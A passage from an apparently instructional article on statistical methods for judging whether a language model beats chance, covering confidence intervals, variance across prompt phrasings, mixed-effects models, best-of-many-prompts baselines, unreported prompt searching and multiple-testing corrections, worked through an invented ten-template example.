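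Two other methods held up well. One was the Wilson interval, which in effect adds about two correct and two incorrect answers to the data. With p̂ for the observed score and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For ten correct answers out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, then updates on the answers, gives almost the same range. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the binomial test, was reliable but wider than necessary.

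Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in clusters. The ordinary and clustered normal approximations both gave intervals that were too narrow for small data sets, and the Wilson interval also failed because it assumes independent answers. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked at all sizes. It has two unknowns, the overall accuracy and how much accuracy varies between clusters. A computer draws many pairs of values for these unknowns, gives more weight to pairs that make the observed results more probable, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted accuracies as the interval.

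They knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data, but Anglin later found that an adjusted Wilson interval can work. Anglin simulated a program that classified texts with 90% accuracy, with about 30 texts from each person and a correlation of about 0.1 within people. An interval that ignored the correlation contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. Anglin's adjustment replaces n with the effective sample size, then reduces it slightly more to account for the small number of people. With both steps, the interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. A bootstrap that resampled people, keeping each person's texts together, did so less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people.

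These results don't show which method is better, because the two simulations differed greatly. In Bowyer and colleagues' clustered data, the correlation was above 0.59 about half the time. A correlation of 0.2 is closer to the conditions in which Anglin tested the adjusted Wilson interval, which is also easy to calculate by hand.

In the invented example, the adjustment makes the 400 answers equivalent to 143 independent ones, or 134 after a further correction for having only 40 queries. The Wilson interval for the model's average accuracy over the ten templates is then 48% to 64%. Treating all 400 answers as independent would give an interval of 51% to 61%, which wrongly appears to rule out guessing.

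## Would the result hold for phrasings that were not tried?

The interval of 48% to 64% is for the model's average accuracy over the ten templates in the invented example. It allows for luck in which queries the evaluator chose, but not in which templates the evaluator wrote. Suppose that templates in general are like these ten, with the model scoring about 50% on most and about 80% on a few. An evaluator who happened to write four of the 80% kind instead of two would have found an average of 62%. A claim about phrasings in general has to allow for this luck in the templates too.

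### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language faced the same problem decades ago. In a typical experiment, a few dozen people respond to a few dozen words, and the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about people and words in general. Researchers used to treat the people as a sample but the words as if no others existed. In 1973, Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A fixed effect would stay the same if the experiment were repeated, whereas a random effect would differ because the repeat would use a different sample.

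Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, retell Clark's example of two researchers who test the same hypothesis with 20 words each. They get statistically significant but contradictory results, because each has treated the peculiarities of their 20 words as facts about the language.

Psychologists continued to make this mistake. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), by Judd, Westfall and Kenny, showed that ignoring the choice of either participants or stimuli can seriously bias a test. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (2017), Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni cite that paper and others in reporting that the false positive rate often exceeds 50% under realistic conditions. They also judged that 63 of the 100 brain-imaging experiments they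 examined should have allowed for the choice of stimuli. They knew of no such study that had treated both people and stimuli as samples.

Ignoring variation between stimuli becomes a bigger problem as more people are tested. Westfall and colleagues ran a set of simulations in which the stimuli varied moderately in their effects. Allowing for this variation reduced the standardized effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Evaluators of language models usually have many queries, which correspond to the participants, and few phrasings, which correspond to the stimuli.

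### Why more queries are not enough

Messing's formula for the variance of the average score explains this pattern. With one answer for each combination of query and phrasing, its last two terms merge into one:

variance of the average = A/N + B/V + E/(NV)

As before, A is the variance between queries and B is the variance between phrasings. E is the variance from the interaction between query and phrasing and from randomness in the answers. Averaging k independent effects divides their variance by k, so the average score over N queries and V phrasings has variance A/N + B/V + E/(NV). Adding queries shrinks A/N and E/(NV) towards zero but does not change B/V.

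The phrasing term also distinguishes a claim about phrasings in general from a claim about only the phrasings tried. If the evaluator draws V phrasings at random from M acceptable ones, the term is (B/V) × (1 − V/M). It is zero when the evaluator has tried all M phrasings, and close to B/V when M is very large.

When every query appears in every template, an evaluator can estimate A, B and E by hand. Suppose again that the model gets 7 queries right with all ten templates, 22 with six and 11 with two. The calculation uses three quantities known as mean squares:

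- MS_Q = V × the variance of the queries' accuracies = 10 × 0.0722 = 0.722
- MS_P = N × the variance of the templates' accuracies = 40 × 0.0168 = 0.673
- MS_E = the remaining variation ÷ [(N − 1)(V − 1)] = 64.34 ÷ 351 = 0.183

The 64.34 is the sum of squared differences between the 400 answers and their average (98.56), minus the parts due to queries (28.16) and templates (6.06). The estimates are then

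A = (MS_Q − MS_E)/V = 0.054, B = (MS_P − MS_E)/N = 0.0123, E = MS_E = 0.183

B is only about 5% of the variance in individual answers, but B/V is 40% of the variance of the average score because there are only ten templates. The standard error is √(0.054/40 + 0.0123/10 + 0.183/400), or 5.5 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for a claim about only these ten templates. The model's 56% is 1.09 standard errors above chance, which gives a p-value of about 0.14 and a 95% interval of 45% to 67%.

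The next table applies the same estimates to tests of other sizes. The last column shows how often an evaluator who ignored B/V would wrongly find a model above chance in a one-sided 5% test when the model's average over all phrasings is exactly 50%.

| Queries | Templates | Standard error without B/V (points) | Standard error with B/V (points) | False positive rate if the evaluator ignores B/V |
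|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 10% |
| 400 | 10 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 28% |
| 4,000 | 10 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 42% |
| 100 | 40 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 9% |
| 40 | 100 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6% |

With ten templates, increasing the number of queries from 400 to 4,000 hardly improves the real precision but makes the apparent precision three times better. Messing found the same in simulations, where ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

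Using few phrasings also limits what a test can detect. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* shows that when every participant sees the same stimuli, adding participants raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a maximum set by the stimuli. In the invented example, unlimited queries would still leave a standard error of 3.5 points. An average of 56% would then give a t of 1.71, below the 1.83 needed in a 5% test with ten templates.

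### A t-test on the ten template scores

A simpler approach is to treat each template's score as one observation and run a t-test. If ȳ is the average of the V scores, c the score expected by chance and s the standard deviation of the scores, then

t = (ȳ − c) ÷ (s/√V)

The model averages 22.4 correct answers per template, against 20 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 5.19, so the standard error is 5.19/√10 = 1.64 and t = 2.4/1.64 = 1.46. With 9 degrees of freedom, the one-sided p-value is about 0.09.

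This test is incomplete because all ten templates share the same 40 queries. If those queries are easy for the model, all ten scores rise together, and the spread between them does not reflect this. The t-test therefore accounts for B/V and E/(NV) but not A/N. Clustering by query, which gave a p-value of 0.08, accounts for A/N and E/(NV) but not B/V.

An evaluator might try to solve this by running both tests and requiring the model to pass each one. Psychologists long followed this rule for people and words. But Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, found that it produces more false positives the more an effect varies across both. Clark had proposed a better solution, called min-F′, which combines the two tests. If F₁ and F₂ are the squares of the two test statistics, then

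min-F′ = F₁F₂ ÷ (F₁ + F₂)

In the example, F₁ is 1.99 and F₂ is 2.14, so min-F′ is 1.03. Its p-value is about 0.16, slightly above the 0.14 from the full variance formula, because min-F′ counts E/(NV) twice. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that min-F′ is very conservative when one of the two sources of variation is small. They also found that a test that ignored one of these sources could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

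The t-test also assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, but templates 9 and 10 score far above the others, which raises the standard deviation along with the average. If eight templates score exactly at chance and the other two are above it by the same amount, t is always 1.5 and p is 0.08, whether those two score 51% or 100%. So with ten templates, the test can't detect a model that performs perfectly with a fifth of phrasings and guesses with the rest.

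### Mixed-effects logistic models

A mixed-effects model handles queries and phrasings in a single analysis. For answers marked right or wrong, the usual choice is a logistic model, which works with the odds of a correct answer. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that the model answers query i correctly in phrasing j, then

log[pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)] = β₀ + uᵢ + wⱼ

The intercept β₀ is the log odds of success for a typical query in a typical phrasing. The query effect uᵢ is positive for easy queries, and the phrasing effect wⱼ is positive for phrasings that work well. Both are random effects, which the model assumes come from bell curves centered on zero. The software estimates the widths of these curves, which lets us draw conclusions about queries and phrasings outside the test.

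To test whether the language model beats chance, the evaluator compares β₀ with the log odds of a correct guess, which are 0 for two options and log(0.25/0.75) = −1.10 for four. One method is to fit the statistical model twice, once with β₀ free and once with β₀ fixed at the chance value. If the language model is guessing, twice the difference in log likelihood (a measure of how well each version fits) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom. If the estimate of β₀ is above chance, the evaluator halves the p-value for a one-sided test. The chi-squared approximation is poor with only a few phrasings, so it is safer to simulate many data sets from the version fixed at chance and count how many give a difference at least as large as the real one.

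A mixed-effects model can still give badly wrong answers if it leaves out a random effect. Barr and colleagues warn of "catastrophically high" false positive rates when researchers let people differ in their average response but not in how strongly they react to the experimental treatment. For testing whether one language model beats chance, the effects that matter are uᵢ and wⱼ. If the evaluator draws several samples of each phrasing of each query, the mixed-effects model also needs a random effect for each combination of query and phrasing, or it will treat the samples as independent. A comparison of two language models should also let the difference between them vary across queries and phrasings.

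A model's accuracy on a typical phrasing may also differ from its average accuracy over phrasings. Suppose all queries have four options and are equally difficult, β₀ is −1.3, and the phrasing effects have a standard deviation of 1.5. The model's accuracy on a typical phrasing is then 21%, below the chance level of 25%, but its average over phrasings is 28%, because helpful phrasings raise accuracy more than unhelpful ones lower it. A test of β₀ would not detect that the average is above chance. An evaluator can estimate the average by simulating many phrasing and query effects from the fitted model, converting each result to a probability, and averaging the probabilities.

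With two options, the typical accuracy is 50% exactly when the average is 50%, if the bell curves are correct, because the curves are symmetrical. In the invented example, eight templates score near 50% and two score 80%, with a median of 51% and an average of 56%. A single bell curve doesn't fit these scores, so an evaluator should look at the individual template scores before relying on the bell-curve model.

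### Mixed models in AI evaluation

NIST's report AI 800-3 (February 2026) applied statistical models of this kind to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but more precise. The added precision depends on additional assumptions, though the fitted model provides some ways to check them. The fitted model also estimates the difficulty of each question. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to how the language models did. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new phrasings as well as new questions has to add the phrasing effect to the statistical model.

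Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute recommend a Bayesian version. Their paper, *HiBayES*, presents software for hierarchical models, which group answers by question, questions by subject area, and so on. Such a model can include prompts as a source of variation. It estimates each group's score partly from the scores of related groups, which is called partial pooling. In the invented example, a simple form of partial pooling would lower the estimate for template 9 from 80% to about 73% and raise the one for template 4 from 45% to 48%, because extreme scores on 40 queries are probably due in part to luck.

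Luettgau and colleagues also object to treating a model as harmless if it scores 24.9% on a benchmark and dangerous if it scores 25.1%, just because the safety threshold is 25%. A Bayesian model instead gives the probability that the true accuracy exceeds a threshold, which can also be the chance level. For the invented example, this probability would be about 86% if the evaluator assumed little in advance. Luettgau and colleagues say their method remains stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. But three or four phrasings provide little information about how much accuracy varies between phrasings, so the result depends heavily on what the evaluator assumed about that variation beforehand.

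Messing's total evaluation error framework treats every stage of an evaluation as a possible source of error, including the wording, the temperature and the language models that act as judges. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small.

In the safety application, three judge models decided whether 141 responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and wording on its own for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% arose because the same wording affected different judges differently. The invented example's 40% is much higher than these two wording figures or Messing's 2.7% for MMLU, but two of its ten templates are exceptional. An evaluator can't know in advance whether a real test will have templates like that.

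### How many phrasings are needed?

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of B it uses. In Kishore's tutorial, simulated grades from four prompts gave an estimated variance between prompts of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996, so the true value could have been almost 19 times the estimate. Kishore recommends using six to ten carefully checked paraphrases.

If phrasing effects follow a bell curve and other noise is negligible, the chi-squared distribution can be used to calculate a 95% interval for the variance between phrasings. Its upper limit is about 14 times the estimate with four phrasings, 6 times with six, 3.3 times with ten and 2.1 times with twenty. Ten phrasings are therefore enough for a rough correction. In the invented example, where other noise is not negligible, B corresponds to a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between templates, with an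 interval of roughly 7 to 28 points.

The best number of phrasings also depends on the budget. For a fixed total of N × V answers, E/(NV) is constant, so the variance of the average is smallest when A/N equals B/V. In the invented example, these ratios are 0.00135 and 0.00123, so 40 queries in ten templates is close to the best way to spend 400 answers in a crossed design. If B were a tenth as large, about 133 queries in three templates would be better. Messing suggests estimating the variance components in a small pilot study before choosing a design. For the safety ratings, Messing projected that going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

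A nested design, in which each query has its own phrasing, can need far fewer answers. Westfall and colleagues point out that if every participant sees different stimuli, the ordinary analysis is correct, because the stimulus effects average out along with the participant effects. The same is true when every query has a different phrasing. Suppose the model's true average is 56% and A, B and E are as estimated above. For an 80% chance of a significant result, a crossed design would need about 200 queries in each of 42 templates, or 8,400 answers, while a nested design would need about 430 queries with one answer each. However, the evaluator would learn almost nothing about which phrasings work, and the calculation assumes that the 430 phrasings are independent. If one language model wrote them all in the same style, the effect of that style would not average out.

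### Phrasings are not drawn at random

All these methods treat the phrasings as a random sample, but evaluators usually write a few wordings that come to mind or ask a language model for some. A critic could reasonably say that "phrasings in general" is then an undefined population, and that B is not the variance of any defined population.

Psychologists have had a similar debate. In the abstract of "The Generalizability Crisis", Yarkoni argues that a hypothesis stated in words and its statistical version must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that most statistical tests in psychology fail this standard. Yarkoni adds that random-effects models place tighter limits on how far a result can generalize than most researchers realize. Yarkoni defends the paper against a critic in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*.

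This is a good reason to make narrower claims, but it does not justify treating phrasings as fixed while still making a claim about phrasings in general. That amounts to setting B to zero, which is a stronger assumption than using an imprecise estimate of it. An evaluator who thinks the population of phrasings is undefined should claim only that the model is above chance on average over the phrasings tried.

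Messing answers the objection by arguing that the phrasings need to be exchangeable, meaning that the evaluator has no reason in advance to expect any one of them to behave differently from the rest. This is a weaker requirement than random sampling, but all the phrasings must still measure the same thing. Kishore advises first deciding what must stay constant, then varying only features that should be irrelevant, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent.

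Evaluators of language models can also create the population they sample from, which was impractical for Clark's contemporaries. They can have a language model write several hundred rewordings, remove those that change the meaning, and draw the test phrasings from the rest at random. Mizrahi and colleagues' collections of about 200 instructions per task would be large enough. The population is then well defined, but it consists of one model's paraphrases, which may be clearer than what people write. A random sample of real users' messages would be better for supporting a claim about how a chatbot serves the public.

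Near-duplicate phrasings can distort the result even when every phrasing is acceptable. If templates 9 and 10 differed only in a comma, they would be closer to one phrasing than two. Counting them as one would lower the model's average from 56% to 53% and raise the p-value of the t-test from 0.09 to 0.18.

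## What can be concluded from the best phrasing?

In the invented example, the t-test on the ten template scores gave a p-value of 0.09, so the evaluator can't show that the model beats chance over phrasings in general. But the model got 32 of the 40 queries right with template 9, and also with template 10. The exact binomial test would give a p-value of 0.00009 for that score if the template had been chosen in advance.

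But the evaluator noticed these two templates because they scored highest, and the highest of ten scores tends to look good even when the model is guessing. A score of 26 out of 40 is significant at the 5% level for a single template, but a model that guesses independently on ten templates has about a 34% chance of reaching 26 at least once.

### The best of ten guessers

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t phrasings with the best of t guessers. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of the n queries right, which comes from the binomial distribution. The best of t independent guessers gets at most k right only if all of them do, so

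P(best score ≤ k) = F(k)ᵗ

The probability that the best score is exactly k is therefore F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ. Multiplying each k by its probability, adding up the results and dividing by n gives the expected accuracy of the best guesser.

With two guessers and two queries, each guesser gets 0, 1 or 2 right with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so F(0) = 1/4, F(1) = 3/4 and F(2) = 1. Squaring these gives 1/16, 9/16 and 1. The better guesser therefore gets 0, 1 or 2 right with probabilities 1/16, 8/16 and 7/16, and averages 1.375 out of 2, or 69%, although each guesser alone averages 50%.

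If a model guesses at random on 100 two-option queries, Yauney and Mimno expect the best of ten phrasings to score 57.5%. With 1,000 queries, it would take more than 10,000 phrasings to reach that score by luck. The invented example has only 40 queries, so the best score from guessing would average about 62%.

A corrected p-value comes from the same distribution. If the best phrasing gets k queries right, the probability that the best of t guessers does at least as well is

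p = 1 − F(k − 1)ᵗ

For 32 correct answers out of 40 with the best of ten templates, the corrected p-value is about 0.0009, so the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that no template has an accuracy above one half. At least one template therefore elicits correct answers more often than chance, but the result does not show which individual queries the model can answer.

If the best phrasing scores above the best guesser's average score, that is much weaker evidence than a small corrected p-value, because the best guesser often scores above that average too. A best score of 25 out of 40 (62.5%) is slightly above the average, but its corrected p-value is 0.55. The lowest score that passes a 5% test is 29, with a corrected p-value of 0.03.

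The result is compatible with the t-test, which tested the average over phrasings. If all ten templates had a true accuracy of 56% and the answers were independent, a test of all 400 answers together would detect above-chance accuracy about 77% of the time, while the test of the best template would detect it only about 22% of the time. A large effect in only one or two templates is easier to detect from the best score than from all the answers together.

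### How much difference the stricter baseline made

Yauney and Mimno tested six models with about 7 billion parameters, compressed to save memory, on 16 tasks with at most 200 questions each. Each prompt included one, two or four worked examples, which made 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples. For most combinations, they tried 200 different choices of examples and kept the best. The best prompt beat the usual chance level in 255 of the 288, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the best score expected from as many random guessers as there were prompts. Five tasks accounted for 51 of the 56. When they repeated the experiments without compressing the models, the 22% share fell to 16%.

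The correction matters less when models do well and few phrasings are tried. Yauney and Mimno also reanalyzed results from Mizrahi and colleagues, who had taken the best of ten paraphrased instructions. Of the results above the usual chance level, only 3.3% fell below the stricter one on one group of tasks, and 6.0% on another.

In a further experiment, the researchers chose the best prompt on three quarters of the questions and tested it on the rest, where it scored above the usual chance level 73% of the time. They then checked how well beating each baseline on the first set of questions predicted this result. The usual baseline gave the correct prediction 82% of the time and the stricter one 79%. In every 100 trials, 27 of the chosen prompts failed on the new questions. The reported error rates imply that about 17 of these had beaten the usual baseline on the first set, and about 5 had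 beaten the stricter one. But about a fifth of the prompts that succeeded on the new questions had not beaten the stricter baseline.

These figures are rough because some of the test sets were tiny. The smallest task had 32 questions, which left eight for the test, and a guesser often scores above chance on so few.

### When the phrasings are correlated

The formula assumes that the t guessers are independent, but a model that guesses may give similar answers to different phrasings of a query. Yauney and Mimno leave this problem for future work. Positive correlation makes the formula too strict, because ten similar guessers have fewer separate chances of a lucky score than ten independent ones. In the extreme case, if a model gives the same answers in every template, the ten templates amount to one guesser.

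If the scores roughly follow a bell curve and every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the best guesser's expected lead over chance is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the best guesser's expected score in the invented example falls from 62% to 59%.

The evaluator can interpret the score of 32 without knowing ρ. The probability that at least one of ten templates reaches 32 by luck is at least 0.00009, the probability for one template, and at most 0.0009, the sum of the ten separate probabilities. The result is significant anywhere in that range. The upper limit holds even when the correlation is negative, which could happen if one template pushes the model towards the first option and another towards the last.

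For a less clear-cut score, a permutation test can account for the correlation. Brain-imaging researchers use this method because they test many neighboring points at once. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes how to record the largest test statistic in each shuffle and compare the real results with the distribution of these maximums. In *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, the shuffles move whole brain images, which preserves the relationships between points.

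An evaluator can do the same with queries by reversing or shuffling all ten answers to a query together, as in the earlier permutation tests, and recording the best template's score each time.

A correction is still needed when the correlation is high. In simulated medical trials with several outcomes, *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* found that uncorrected 5% tests produced at least one false positive about 8% of the time when the correlation was 0.8.

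Similarity also helps explain why researchers can reuse a test set many times without badly inflating the scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet test. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. By accounting for this similarity, the researchers could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models as they could without it.

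Li and Long (2026, *The Price of Choosing Examples*) measured how much picking the best prompt inflates its accuracy. They wrote 64 prompt recipes for sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, chose the best on 64 questions, and tested it on separate ones. On average, its accuracy was 2.3 points lower on the new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points lower for GPT-4.1 mini. Their theoretical limit on the inflation from a search of this size was 18 points.

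Li and Long attribute the small gap partly to correlated errors and partly to real differences between recipes, whose error rates ranged from 9% to 37% for Qwen. A recipe that really is better can win without much luck. But when a model is guessing, no recipe is better than another, so these small gaps don't justify skipping the correction when testing against chance.

### Counting a query as known if any phrasing succeeds

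Evaluators sometimes count a query as known if any phrasing of it produces the correct answer. This is much more generous than choosing one template for all 40 queries. If a model with no knowledge guesses independently among four options for each of ten phrasings, at least one guess is correct with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The model would therefore appear to know about 38 of the 40 queries.

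The true chance level depends on how the model guesses. It is 25% if the model repeats the same guess in every phrasing, and 100% if it gives all four options across the phrasings. The evaluator can calculate the level from the answers. If the correct option was assigned at random and the model gave d different options across the phrasings of a query, the probability that they include the correct one is d/4. The chance level is the average of this probability over all queries. For example, a model that gives one answer throughout on half of the queries, and three different answers on the other half, has a chance level of (1/4 + 3/4)/2 = 50%.

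The same problem affects Pass@k, a common measure of the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that Pass@k approaches 100% as k grows if the model has any chance of giving each correct answer. On one set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, a model with poor accuracy solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. Random guessing from those 30 values would solve 97% of the problems within 100 attempts.

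Dragoi and colleagues instead report the share of problems that a model solves at a rate of at least τ. If G(τ) is that share, then

Pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of G(τ), with more weight on low success rates. With k = 10, half the weight is on rates below 6.7%. Across five mathematics tasks, their untrained base model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. The same formula applies to phrasings if the evaluator draws them at random from a large collection.

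*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) recommends requiring correct answers over repeated trials, and calls six correct out of ten too lenient. With five options, a model that guesses independently each time would meet even that standard on 0.6% of queries. But a model that repeats its first guess every time would be right all ten times on 20% of them.

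### Choosing on some queries and testing on others

The simplest way to avoid these corrections is to choose a phrasing using one set of queries and test it on another. The test then involves only one phrasing, so the ordinary binomial test applies no matter how many phrasings the evaluator tried first. All phrasings of a query must be in the same set, or the answers used to choose the phrasing will be related to those used to test it.

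*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this is necessary even though writing prompts does not train the model, because choosing and scoring a prompt on the same texts causes the bias.

Splitting a small test makes it less likely to detect a template that works. If the evaluator in the invented example chose a template on 20 queries and tested it on the other 20, the template would need 15 correct answers to pass. A template with a true accuracy of 80% would get them about 80% of the time. With all 40 queries and the correction for ten templates, it would need 29 correct answers and would get them about 91% of the time. The corrected test is therefore better for showing that some phrasing works when queries are scarce. The held-out score is better for estimating how accurate the chosen phrasing will be in use, because the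 selection has not inflated it. An evaluator who can write 40 new queries and test the chosen template on them gets both advantages, since the template would pass about 99% of the time.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SIREN, which randomly splits the queries in half. It uses one half to give each prompt a weight and the other half to score the prompts, then averages over many splits so that the result depends less on any one of them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared SIREN with reporting the highest score, using 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The highest score exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the subject and the prompt search method. It often made a tuned prompt look better than the default when the tuned prompt was worse by the reference value.

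However, much of that difference may not be inflation. The reference value uses SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal at the setting used in the main experiments. In the invented example, the same weights would give about 58%, close to the plain average of 56% and far from the best template's 80%. SIREN is therefore a poor choice for an evaluator who wants the accuracy of the best phrasing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap mixes estimation error with differences between the reporting rules.

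### Unreported searching

The corrected p-value is only as accurate as the value of t, which evaluators rarely report. Yauney and Mimno checked 20 papers on prompting with worked examples from a 2023 conference. Six used several prompts, three identified the score they reported as the best, and one of those three reported how many times it had used the questions.

Every choice the evaluator makes after seeing scores increases the number of combinations searched. Ten phrasings, two scoring rules and three versions of a model give 60 combinations. On 40 two-option queries, the best of 60 random guessers would score about 68% on average. A score of 29 out of 40, which passed the test when corrected for ten templates, has a p-value of 0.18 when corrected for 60 combinations.

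Searching in stages can cover more possibilities than it seems to. Suppose an evaluator tries four instructions, keeps the best, and then does the same with four ways of choosing worked examples and four ways of arranging them. Li and Long count this as choosing from all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, even though the evaluator scored far fewer. If the evaluator also reads the failed queries and rewrites the phrasing to fix them, the new wording may contain clues to the answers, and only new queries can give a fair test. New queries are also needed if the evaluator drops queries after seeing the results, because with enough queries to choose from, even a guesser can have a perfect score on the ones that remain.

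Published scores show signs of such searching. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They compared each model's published scores with its scores on about 40 plausible prompts per task. For most models, the published scores tended to be above the median, though some were well below it. Giving one model its best prompts while the others kept their defaults moved it from fifth place to third. They note that this can happen without intent to mislead, if developers publish the prompt that worked best for them.

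The effect is greater when researchers can also choose the model. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks and used the labels to test hypotheses. By choosing a model and one of a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses that were not true.

Developers can also search over versions of a model. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, some companies privately tested several versions and published only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimated by simulation that testing ten versions raises the highest score by about 100 points. Messing estimated that with 27 versions, the number of Llama 4 variants that Meta tested, noise alone raises the highest score by 45 points for human votes and 56 for a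 single AI judge with one prompt. Averaging over five prompts and three judges reduced the increase to 32. Messing projects that with more votes per model, the figure for human votes would fall to 10, but the single judge's would still be 41, because more data does not remove the effect of using one judge and one prompt.

One safeguard is to commit to a procedure before the results exist. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest publicly registering the prompts and analysis, then running them on the next suitable model released. They tried this on two tasks with no real effect. In 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other, configurations that produced a false effect in one model did not produce one in the next model.

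The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The task asked which of two days' meals had fewer calories, and a configuration counted as producing a false effect if the model chose the second day for at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model answering at random would fall short of that threshold 69% of the time. Switching models also doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know whether one particular model beats chance. The equivalent safeguard for that evaluator is to register the phrasing and the scoring rule before writing new queries.

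If the evaluator runs no new queries, they should report every phrasing, scoring rule and model version they tried, with all the scores, and say how they chose the best one. Readers who suspect that the list is incomplete can calculate how much unreported searching would explain the result. The corrected p-value for the best template's 32 out of 40 would rise above 0.05 only if the evaluator had tried more than about 560 independent combinations. For a score of 29, 16 combinations would be enough.

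## In how many phrasings is the model above chance?

The corrected test of the best template showed that the model in the invented example beats chance with at least one of the ten templates. To find how many, an evaluator might test each template separately and count the p-values at or below 0.05. Templates 9 and 10 each have a p-value of 0.00009. The next smallest is 0.32, for template 5, so the count is two.

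This kind of counting generally overstates the number. If the model guesses with eight templates and the scores are independent, at least one will reach the pass mark of 26 out of 40 about 28% of the time, and the count will then be too high. The problem grows with the number of phrasings. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, point out that 100 independent tests of effects that don't exist give five significant results on average, and at least one 99.4% of the time. They were writing about researchers who compared two language-processing programs on many data sets and commonly counted the significant differences in this way.

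### The partial conjunction test

Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller introduced a better method, the partial conjunction test, in 2008 with brain imaging in mind, and Dror and colleagues applied it to language processing. If the model is truly above chance in k of N phrasings, the null hypothesis is that k is less than a chosen number u.

The evaluator sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and calls the u-th smallest p₍ᵤ₎. In the Bonferroni form of the test, the combined p-value is

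p = (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

or 1 if the product is larger than 1. The multiplier comes from the case in which a false positive is most likely. In that case, exactly u − 1 effects are real, and they are so strong that their p-values are practically zero. The u-th smallest p-value is then the smallest of the other N − u + 1, all of which come from guessing. Each of these has at most a probability t of falling to t or below, so the probability that at least one does is at most (N − u + 1) × t. That limit holds however the p-values are related to one another.

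For the ten templates, the calculation is short.

| u | Null hypothesis: the model is above chance with… | u-th smallest p-value | Multiplier | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no template | 0.00009 | 10 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | at most one template | 0.00009 | 9 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | at most two templates | 0.32 | 8 | 1 |

The evaluator starts at u = 1 and increases u until the test fails to reject the null hypothesis. The last u for which the test did reject is the estimated count. Here that is 2, so the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the model is above chance with at least 2 of these 10 templates. Trying several values of u requires no further correction. If the model is actually above chance with k templates, the evaluator can overstate that number only by rejecting the null hypothesis for u = k + 1. This is a single true hypothesis, so the test rejects it with probability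 at most 5%.

The plain count was also two, but the two methods can easily give different counts. If the model had got 26 right with template 5 instead of 22, the plain count would have been three, but the partial conjunction test would still have supported only two. For the test to support three, the model would have needed 29 correct answers with a third template, because 28 gives a combined p-value of 8 × 0.0083, or 0.066.

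The estimated count is a lower limit, so the model may also be slightly above chance with some of the other eight templates. Near-duplicate phrasings are also counted separately. Dror and colleagues consider the method most useful when the data sets differ substantially, for example in language or subject. When the data sets could just as well be merged, they prefer to ask only whether there is an effect in at least one of them.

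### Fisher's form

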